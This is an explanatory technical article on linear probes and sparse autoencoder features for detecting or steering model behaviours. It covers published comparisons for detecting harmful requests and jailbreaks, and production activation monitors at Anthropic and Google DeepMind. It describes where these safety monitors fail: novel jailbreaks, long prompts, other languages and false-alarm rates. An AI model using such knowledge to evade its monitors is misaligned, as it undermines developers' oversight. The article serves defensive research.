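# Supervised probes and sparse autoencoder features for detecting or removing a known model behaviour

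## What a probe is and what a sparse feature is

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two tools for finding out what a language model represents internally, and for changing it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The property might be, for instance, that the model is about to invent a fact. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that learns, without labels, to break the same activations up into thousands of recurring parts, called features. People then inspect the features and name them.

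Researchers widely used probing between 2016 and 2019 to test whether a network's layers carried information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), SAEs descend from 1990s research on sparse coding in vision and were in use on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

Developers often want to detect or stop a known behaviour in a model, such as inventing citations, refusing harmless requests or writing in a style that nobody asked for. A probe is trained to target that one behaviour, but it needs labelled examples. A published sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the model may already contain a feature that matches the behaviour. Which works better is an empirical question, and the experiments are hard to interpret without exact definitions, because "using an SAE" can mean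 at least three different things.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell ,$$

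where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector on its own. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector at one layer for one token is an *activation*, written $h$ from here on. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that turns up often in this literature, there are 26 layers and $d$ is 2,304.

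Both tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that go under this name. One is that a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation. Another is that pushing the activation along some direction changes what the model writes. The last is that an activation is a sum of such directions, each with its own strength:

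$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i .$$

In the ordinary geometry of activations, the direction used to read a concept is not guaranteed to be the one to push along when steering the model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) recounts that Park and colleagues, who formalised the hypothesis in 2024, defined probing and steering separately and needed a special way of measuring angles, a "causal inner product", to connect them.

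Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They count the success of probes and steering as evidence for it, but they also list many concepts that do not fit a single direction. A related idea, superposition, is that models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap a little. Superposition also remains a hypothesis for large models, but overlap between directions causes most of the practical problems described below.

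### Linear probes and differences in means

To build a linear probe, a developer collects texts with the behaviour ($y=1$) and without it ($y=0$), runs the model on them, and saves one activation per text, often the one at the last token. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + c)}} .$$

Training picks the vector $w$ and the number $c$ that minimise

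$$-\sum_j \big[\, y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first part penalizes confident mistakes. The second keeps $w$ small, which matters a lot when there are a few hundred examples and a few thousand dimensions, because some direction will almost always separate the training set perfectly by chance. The trained probe consists of $d+1$ numbers, and it flags an input when $p$ exceeds a threshold the developer sets.

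Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC, which is independent of the threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

A probe with a high score may be detecting something that merely accompanies the behaviour in the training texts, such as their length or topic. One safeguard is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which trains a second probe on the same activations with random labels and measures how much better the real probe does. This identifies a probe that is simply fitting noise, but not one that relies on a real but accidental cue. A detector that relies on such a cue will fail under distribution shift, when the texts it is used on differ from those it was trained on.

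There is an even simpler way to get a direction, which is to subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0 ,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the mean activation on examples with the behaviour and $\mu_0$ the mean on examples without it. This is the *difference in means*. It involves no fitting at all. It can serve as a detector (compute $v\cdot h$ and apply a threshold), though its main use is in steering, which means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output.

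The two directions are close relatives. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the link through the Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for the direction that best separates two groups:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) .$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations vary among examples with the same label. Multiplying the difference in means by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with enough data finds the same direction. So a probe is roughly a difference in means corrected for background variation. This correction helps detect the behaviour, but it can be the wrong choice when editing activations to change it.

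### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $i$ is an *SAE feature*. It has a strength $z_i$ on each token and a fixed direction $d_i$ in activation space. The list is several times longer than the activation; Barez and colleagues give four to eight times as the standard for middle layers. Training runs over activations from a large body of text and minimises

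$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second encourages few active features by penalising the sum of their strengths. Penalising the number of non-zero strengths would be more direct, but that count gives the training procedure no gradient to follow. The sum does, but penalising it also weakens features that should be strong. Newer designs avoid this problem. A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets strengths below it to zero. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

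Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". Each row of the encoder is a linear classifier with a threshold, but unlike with an ordinary probe, nobody chose what it should classify. The labels are added later, usually by a pipeline that shows another language model the texts on which a feature is strongest and asks for a description. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such descriptions for Gemma Scope.

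The dictionary may not contain a feature for the behaviour the developer cares about. Training favours features that help reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text, and a feature for a rare behaviour contributes little to that. Even a suitable feature may miss some cases. In feature absorption, a general feature stays at zero on cases that a narrower feature has taken over. For example, a feature for invented facts might be inactive on invented court rulings because those have their own feature.

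### Four options that go under two names

A developer who wants to use all this has four distinct options.

The first is an SAE feature chosen by its description. The developer only has to search the catalogue for something like "fabricated references" and try the feature on a few texts. This doesn't require a labelled set for the task, but without one the developer can't estimate how often the feature is wrong.

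An SAE feature chosen with labels starts from labelled texts instead and ranks all features by how well their activity matches the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did this with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They recorded on what share of a post's tokens each feature was active, matched features to tags by a score that combines precision and recall, and discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts. For most of the sites the entire experiment, steering tests included, fits within 24 hours on a single node of H100 processors. (How well a feature chosen for its match then steers the model is a separate matter, for the section on making a model write about a chosen concept.)

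An SAE probe is a classifier trained on labelled data, like any probe, but it takes the strengths $z$ as its input. A probe on raw activations is the logistic regression above.

| Option | Labels for the behaviour | Work to set up | Cost per token in use | What must exist already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by description | None, beyond a few texts for a sanity check | A search through a catalogue | One dot product and a threshold with JumpReLU; the whole encoder with top-k | A trained SAE for this model and layer, with descriptions |
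| SAE feature chosen with labels | Enough to rank thousands of features | Encode the labelled texts, score every feature | The same | A trained SAE |
| SAE probe | A labelled training set | Encode the labelled texts, fit a classifier | The whole encoder, then a weighted sum | A trained SAE |
| Probe on raw activations | A labelled training set | Fit $d+1$ numbers | One dot product | Nothing |

All four methods need access to the model's activations, so none of them works on a model that a developer can reach only through a text interface. They can differ greatly in how much computation they take to run. For a model with 2,304 dimensions and an SAE eight times as wide, the whole encoder takes about 42 million multiplications per token, while a raw probe takes 2,304. If no SAE exists for the model, the developer must train one first, which takes far more computation than anything else in the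 table.

SAE probes are the option most open to misunderstanding. Suppose somebody applies a raw probe $w$ to the SAE's reconstruction instead of to the activation itself. Then

$$w\cdot\hat h = w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\, z_i ,$$

which is already an SAE probe, with weight $w\cdot d_i$ on feature $i$. So an SAE probe can imitate any raw probe, except for whatever the reconstruction loses. It has many more weights to fit besides. If it wins, it must win because the sparse features steer training towards a better choice from few or messy labels, or because the encoder's thresholds expose something that no single direction captures. If it loses, lost information or overfitting is the likely culprit.

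An experiment that compares an SAE probe with a raw probe therefore changes only the input, since the supervision is the same. If it instead compares a trained probe with a feature picked by its description, both the input and the supervision differ, and it is unclear which difference explains a win for the probe. Barez and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that supervised methods often beat SAEs on both detection and steering where labels exist, while SAEs remain preferable for discovering concepts nobody had in mind. That seems a sensible prior, but it offers little guidance to a developer with thirty labels, or with labels that are partly wrong.

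### Ways to remove a behaviour

The simplest edit subtracts a fixed amount of a direction from every activation:

$$h' = h - \alpha v .$$

The direction $v$ can be a difference in means, a probe's weight vector or an SAE feature's $d_i$. Adding it strengthens the behaviour and subtracting it weakens it. But $\alpha$ is the same everywhere, so the edit is as strong on replies that never had the behaviour as on those that did.

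Projecting out adapts the amount to the activation. With $v$ scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v ,$$

and afterwards nothing is left along $v$. Some methods repeat this, fitting a new probe to the edited activations each time and projecting out the direction it finds, until no linear probe can recover the concept.

Clamping works through the SAE. It sets one feature's strength to a fixed value $\alpha$ and decodes. Since the SAE's copy of the activation is imperfect, Jørgensen and Hansen, who follow the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, add the reconstruction error $h-\hat h$ back in at the end. The terms then cancel and leave something very plain:

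$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f .$$

Only the term for feature $f$ remains. With $\alpha = 0$, the edit subtracts $d_f$ multiplied by the activation the encoder computed, and it does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive.

The last method is the conditional intervention: steer only where a detector's score passes a threshold. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, make this part of their definition of steering, as a function that changes the activation when some condition $C$ holds. With a probe as the detector,

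$$h' = \begin{cases} h-\alpha v & \text{if } w\cdot h + c > \theta\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition is meant to limit off-target effects, which are changes in anything other than the targeted behaviour. Clamping a feature to zero has such a condition built in, because it edits only the tokens where the feature is active. Clamping it to a high value, as people do to make a model talk about something, edits every token.

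### Reading and writing directions in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the behaviour lies along $b=(1,0)$ and a harmless concept lies along $u=(0.6,0.8)$, so the two overlap, with $b\cdot u=0.6$. An ordinary reply contains two units of the harmless concept and none of the behaviour, so its activation is $2u=(1.2,1.6)$. Projecting $b$ out of it leaves $(0,1.6)$, which reduces the projection onto $u$ from 2 to 1.28. The edit has therefore damaged a reply that had none of the behaviour to remove.

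Now take a different direction for reading, $w=(0.8,-0.6)$. It gives $w\cdot u = 0$ and $w\cdot b = 0.8$. For any mixture of the two concepts, $(w\cdot h)/0.8$ is therefore the exact amount of the behaviour, however much of the harmless concept is present. The edit

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{0.8}\, b$$

reads with $w$ and writes along $b$. The table compares it with the alternatives on the ordinary reply and on one that also contains three units of the behaviour. A perfect edit would return $(1.2,1.6)$ in both columns.

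| Edit | Ordinary reply, $2u=(1.2,\,1.6)$ | With the behaviour, $3b+2u=(4.2,\,1.6)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract $3b$ always | $(-1.8,\,1.6)$ | $(1.2,\,1.6)$ |
| Project out $b$ | $(0,\,1.6)$ | $(0,\,1.6)$ |
| Project out $w$ | $(1.2,\,1.6)$ | $(2.28,\,3.04)$ |
| Read with $w$, write along $b$ | $(1.2,\,1.6)$ | $(1.2,\,1.6)$ |

The third row shows the result of training a good probe and using its weights as the direction to remove. The edit doesn't harm ordinary replies, but it turns the behaviour into a surplus of the harmless concept, since $(2.28, 3.04)$ is $3.8u$.

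Training would produce $w$ if the harmless concept varies a lot within both groups of examples, because the inverse covariance then removes the $u$ part of $b$ and leaves a vector along $(0.8,-0.6)$. The difference in means is $b$ itself if the harmless concept is equally common in the two groups. If the examples with the behaviour average $3b+2u$ and the others average $u$, the difference is $3b+u$, and subtracting it also removes harmless content. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this sort of contamination from concepts that co-occur in the data.

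An SAE whose two features write along $b$ and $u$ would need the encoder row $w/0.8=(1,-0.75)$ for the behaviour, and clamping that feature to zero gives the last row of the table. A probe paired with a difference in means can make the same edit. It can also act as a gate, for example by subtracting $3b$ when $w\cdot h$ exceeds 1 and otherwise leaving the activation alone. This gate always subtracts the same amount, so a reply with only 1.5 units of the behaviour would end up with minus 1.5.

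The example avoids one difficulty because it has only two concepts in two dimensions. If we add another harmless concept along $(0,-1)$, its dot product with $w$ is 0.6, so the edit would subtract $0.75b$ on text with no trace of the behaviour. No other $w$ helps, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both harmless concepts. Real models constantly face this problem because of superposition. A threshold somewhat above 0.6 fixes it here but misses weak cases of the behaviour. The learned thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE and $\theta$ in a gated edit serve this purpose.

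*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. If one channel records a brain signal plus interference, perhaps from the heartbeat, and a second records only the interference, the best way to read the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first. A classifier therefore gives the two channels weights of equal size and opposite sign, even though the second contains no brain signal, so the weights don't show where the signal is. The paper's remedy is to multiply the classifier's weights by the covariance of the data. This recovers the signal's direction, which for the Fisher discriminant is the difference between the class means.

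Does the gap show up in actual models? Sadeghi and Becker tested it in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They moved in steps between the two kinds of direction by way of

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe-like direction and a very large one gives the difference in means. To keep the comparison fair they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. Probing was best at a moderate $\lambda$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on true against false answers and on positive against negative reviews; the difference in means managed 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was best nearer the difference in means, in every model and for both concepts. For truthfulness the gap was wide: at the setting where probing peaked, the direction had only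 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means did. The directions came from the formula and not from trained logistic regressions, so the exact figures may not carry over to an off-the-shelf probe, but the pattern is what the geometry predicts.

A single direction can sometimes both detect a behaviour and control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a vector in Gemma 2 2B that showed whether the model would wrap its output in code markup and, when added, stopped it from doing so. But for questions about invented places and things, the detecting direction lay about 83 degrees from the one that produced refusals, and adding a difference in means made the model refuse less often, the opposite of what they wanted. The angle deserves little weight, since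 this is a preprint from a small company and the refusal direction came from a short hand-picked list of opening words. The paper also concludes that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. The failure of the difference in means is more useful to know about, because subtracting averages gives the direction along which two sets of prompts differ, which need not be the direction that drives the model's response to them.

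### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Most behaviours worth detecting are rare, and this changes what counts as a good detector. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 replies and the detector has a recall of 90%. In 100,000 replies there are 100 true cases, of which it catches 90. If it also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 harmless replies, that makes 999 false alarms, and precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% there are about 100 false alarms and precision is about 47%. In general, with base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

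$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the false-positive rate here would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 means that a recall of 90% comes with a false-positive rate of about 5%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the alarms would then be correct. Even a small increase in AUROC, from 0.98 to 0.99, can halve the number of false alarms.

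How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. A precision of 8% may be intolerable if a human has to review every flagged reply, but acceptable if each flag only triggers a mild edit. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the gate edits 999 of the 99,900 harmless replies in every 100,000, whereas an unconditional edit would change all of them.

Detectors that score single tokens need even more care if an alarm on any token flags the whole reply. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens then flags about 5% of harmless replies that are 500 tokens long, if the errors fall independently. Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. On a test set of 1,000 harmless replies, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises one false alarm on average and a detector with a rate of 0.3% raises three, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

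## Detecting harmful requests

A developer who wants to detect harmful requests knows what to look for and can collect labelled examples, which should favour a linear probe. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all had large SAEs of their own, still had reasons to hope that sparse features would do better. Anthropic tested this in 2024, and the other two did so in 2025.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

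In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that they had tried to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They trained one logistic regression on the strengths of SAE features and another on raw activations, both from the model's middle layer. Both used the same labels, so the main difference was the input. The penalty on the weights also differed, using their absolute values for features and their squares for raw activations. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

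Most of the data was synthetic. The team trained on one synthetic set and tested on several others, plus one that they labelled "human". They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had an SAE with a million features. They added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data, and in the run where they measured the effect, this improved the feature classifier on every set except the human one. The extra text needs no labels, but it means the SAEs had already been trained on a lot of material close to the task, which isn't true of a general-purpose SAE that someone downloads.

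A prompt has many tokens, while a classifier needs a single list of numbers. The team either took the values at the last token alone or took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt,

$$m_i = \max_t z_{t,i} ,$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $t$. With the maximum, a feature that was active on one word near the beginning still counts at the end. This suits SAE features, which are zero on most tokens, so that any positive value is informative. A single coordinate of a raw activation usually has no meaning by itself, and there is less reason to care about its maximum.

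The result depended largely on the pooling method. With max pooling, features beat raw activations on every synthetic set, although the team described their performance in the small model as "similar—or perhaps slightly stronger". On the human set, using the last token worked better than max pooling, and raw activations slightly beat features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspected overfitting, because max pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt and the synthetic data contained accidental patterns it could learn. The human set is presumably the closest to real use, so the features' slight loss there probably matters more to a developer than their wins on synthetic data.

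The feature classifier's advantage over the raw one grew under one distribution shift. When the team converted one of the synthetic sets into several other languages and encodings, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on the converted prompts and the raw one had 0.90.

The other advantage was that people could interpret the classifier. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to formatting instructions, which have nothing to do with biology. It was active on 10 to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones. When the team removed it and retrained, scores fell on most of the synthetic sets and barely changed on the human one, as one would expect if the classifier had been exploiting a quirk of the synthetic data. The team also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt using a short series of yes-or-no tests on single features. The trees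 scored worse than logistic regression, but trees trained on features beat trees trained on raw activations, and a person can check one quickly.

Where classifiers on features did worse, the team could close the gap by adding the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Surprisingly, a classifier on the residual alone did about as well as the others. The team guessed that the penalty on the sum of feature strengths weakens every feature a little, which leaves traces of all of them in the residual. They concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

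### Google DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, published a much less favourable result in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that also contained a jailbreak, which is text written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

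The team chose this task partly because they thought SAEs would have an advantage. A raw probe has thousands of weights, so it can learn spurious correlations that hold in data from the same source as its training data but not elsewhere. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have features for these. A classifier limited to a few features would then have to rely on the relevant concepts, and would still work when the jailbreaks changed.

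The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections, and added four jailbreaks. Some prompts kept their alarming text but were made harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Each label reflected the user's intent, whether or not the model refused. The shifted test set drew on other collections and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the shifted test set. The experiments used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

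| Classifier | AUROC, familiar jailbreaks | AUROC, new jailbreaks and sources |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on the reconstruction, original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Probe on the reconstruction, SAE with extra chat training | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| SAE probe on a few dozen features at most | Near perfect | Below the raw probe |
| Best single SAE feature | Too weak to fit the training set | Below the raw probe, though close in some cases |

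The reconstruction rows show the raw probe's AUROC minus the losses that Smith and colleagues report, assuming those losses are also in AUROC. If the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a drop in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.951 raises the false-positive rate at 90% recall from about 0.1% to about 14%.

The team selected 2 to 50 features for each SAE probe, either by the difference in average strength between the two classes or with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results. Between 5 and 20 features (the post gives both figures) were enough to classify familiar prompts almost perfectly. When the jailbreaks changed, the SAE probes' performance fell more than the raw probe's, although the team had predicted the opposite.

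A probe on the SAE's reconstruction can use every feature in the dictionary at once, and it also performed worse, so having too few features can't be the whole explanation. Its losses on familiar prompts were tiny, so the SAE seems to have discarded information that the classifier needed only when the prompts changed.

The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on the wrong text. The published SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own conversations. So the team trained new SAEs on chats alone and, separately, continued training the old ones on chats. Both approaches helped about equally. The best single feature improved a good deal, but the improvement closed only about half the gap to the raw probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the mixture made no significant difference.

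Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure and guess that a mixture of them is responsible. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the labelling rules. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. Or it may represent accidental cues as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case sparsity would not favour the meaningful ones. This last possibility is the biggest problem for the original argument, and the team's own data contained an example of it.

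In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling the two collections apart appeared to detect question marks. The team found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before making the final comparison. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. But in a study of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

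The team acknowledged that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", because the raw probe learned from data that an SAE had helped to clean. On the original data, the raw probe would presumably have learned to use the question marks as well, and done worse on new prompts. The SAE therefore deserves some credit for the raw probe's result, but the SAE probe benefited from the same cleaning and still lost. A developer can also get this benefit without running an SAE in the finished detector. Since the flaw is in the data, an SAE for a different model may expose it, and the developer can then train a raw probe on the corrected set.

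After the project, the team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs. They wrote that the probing result alone would not have been enough reason to do so. But other groups had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering around the same time, and the successes that the team knew of were mostly in niche settings. They planned to keep SAEs for exploratory work, such as debugging a model's unexplained failures.

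### Did the experiment test SAEs?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the replies to the post that the experiment had tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts from a reasonable vocabulary. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield sparse probes that generalise better. If the hypothesis is false, that counts against using interpretability for this purpose, whichever tool supplies the concepts. He also thought there had never been a strong reason to believe the hypothesis.

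Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that people want to use these tools to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a probe can do this and they can't. He would have accepted a slightly worse result from the SAE, but he took a large gap as a sign that it had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was poor.

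Marks seems right about the classifiers with a few features. If the model has no compact representation of harmful intent, even a perfect dictionary would need many features to express it, and restricting the classifier to five or twenty would hurt performance. But his objection doesn't cover the other results. A perfect SAE would lose nothing in reconstruction, whereas the Gemma Scope SAE lost about 0.05 of AUROC on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE on chat data improved the scores without changing the model, so SAE quality accounted for part of the gap. The experiment is therefore evidence about both the SAE and the model's representation of harmful intent, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

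Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the features and decides which ones the classifier may use. Nobody did this in the DeepMind experiment. The training procedure chose the features by how well they matched the labels, so it used their sparsity but not their descriptions. Human selection could help when a developer knows a cue is misleading but cannot collect data without it, which was not the case for harmful requests because the team could fix the data.

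### A more favourable result from OpenAI

A month later, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reported that SAE probes usually beat probes on raw activations in a version of GPT-4o. The main moderation dataset was 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for categories such as harassment and violence. The SAE had about half a million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The classifier took each feature's maximum activation over the passage and used the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes.

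Max-pooling over tokens substantially improved the SAE probe but made the raw probe worse, so the raw baseline in the main comparison used only the last token. Some of the SAE probe's advantage may therefore come from using the whole passage. Smith and colleagues suspected that an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, would also do well on their task. Tillman and Mossing did not include one in their main comparison.

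In OpenAI's tests under distribution shift, the SAE probe did worse in two of four cases than a raw probe with the same score on familiar data. The weakness appeared when the classifiers were trained on English and tested on other languages, which conflicts with Anthropic's result on translated prompts. One possible explanation is that Anthropic trained its SAE on extra text about the subject of the task, and OpenAI did not.

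Tillman and Mossing preferred a third method, prompted probing, when the developer can spare the extra computation. The developer appends a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, runs the model on the result and trains a raw probe on the last token. This needed fewer labels than the other methods and generalised at least as well as an ordinary raw probe in all four cases. However, the model has to process the text a second time, which loses the main advantage of a probe. For developers who can't spare the computation for this second pass, they recommended an SAE probe if the developer has enough computation to train an SAE, and an ordinary raw probe otherwise.

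### Activation monitors in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since described monitors for real traffic, and both use probes on raw activations. Neither reports a comparison with SAE probes in its main tests, so their choice is weaker evidence for raw-activation probes than a direct comparison would be. They may have chosen raw activations partly because an SAE probe needs extra computation to run the whole encoder.

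*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of the guarded model while it writes a reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. By the paper's calculation, a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier would need about 8 billion.

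A monitor of this kind has to judge a reply before it is complete, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening and have opposite labels, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ and then minimise

$$\sum_t \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}\; L(y,\bar z_t) ,$$

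where $L$ is the usual logistic loss, $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can stay calm during a harmless opening. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, which makes it expensive.

The team tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to obtain harmful information. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the Haiku classifier made fairly different mistakes, and together they did substantially better than either alone.

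Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmless, so the refusal rate doesn't give the system's precision. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also relies on probe classifiers to monitor that model for cyber misuse.

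Google DeepMind's monitor is for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they write that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Four of them had also worked on the negative SAE result. Their main difficulty was prompt length. They trained on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, and a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens then failed on long inputs. The probe they selected passes each activation through a small neural network to get $y_j$, scores it as $v\cdot y_j$ and learns an attention weight $a_j$. It then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

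$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j} .$$

The probe uses ten such attention heads by default. It is not strictly linear, though it still learns from labels on raw activations. The table compares it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted separately to classify the request.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short harmless security questions flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Weighted error |
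|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is still too high for automatic refusals. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the probe caught every one, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination that used the probe for clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sent about 8% of prompts to the larger model and had a lower weighted error than either did alone, although the error bars were wide.

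## Classifying text when labels are few, wrong or synthetic

The teams that built monitors for harmful requests had thousands of labelled prompts, but a developer who has just noticed an unwanted behaviour may have only ten examples, or a few hundred that users labelled carelessly. SAE features should help most in this situation. With ten examples, training a probe on raw activations can easily produce a direction that fits them by chance, while a classifier on SAE features only needs to use the right feature, if the dictionary contains one.

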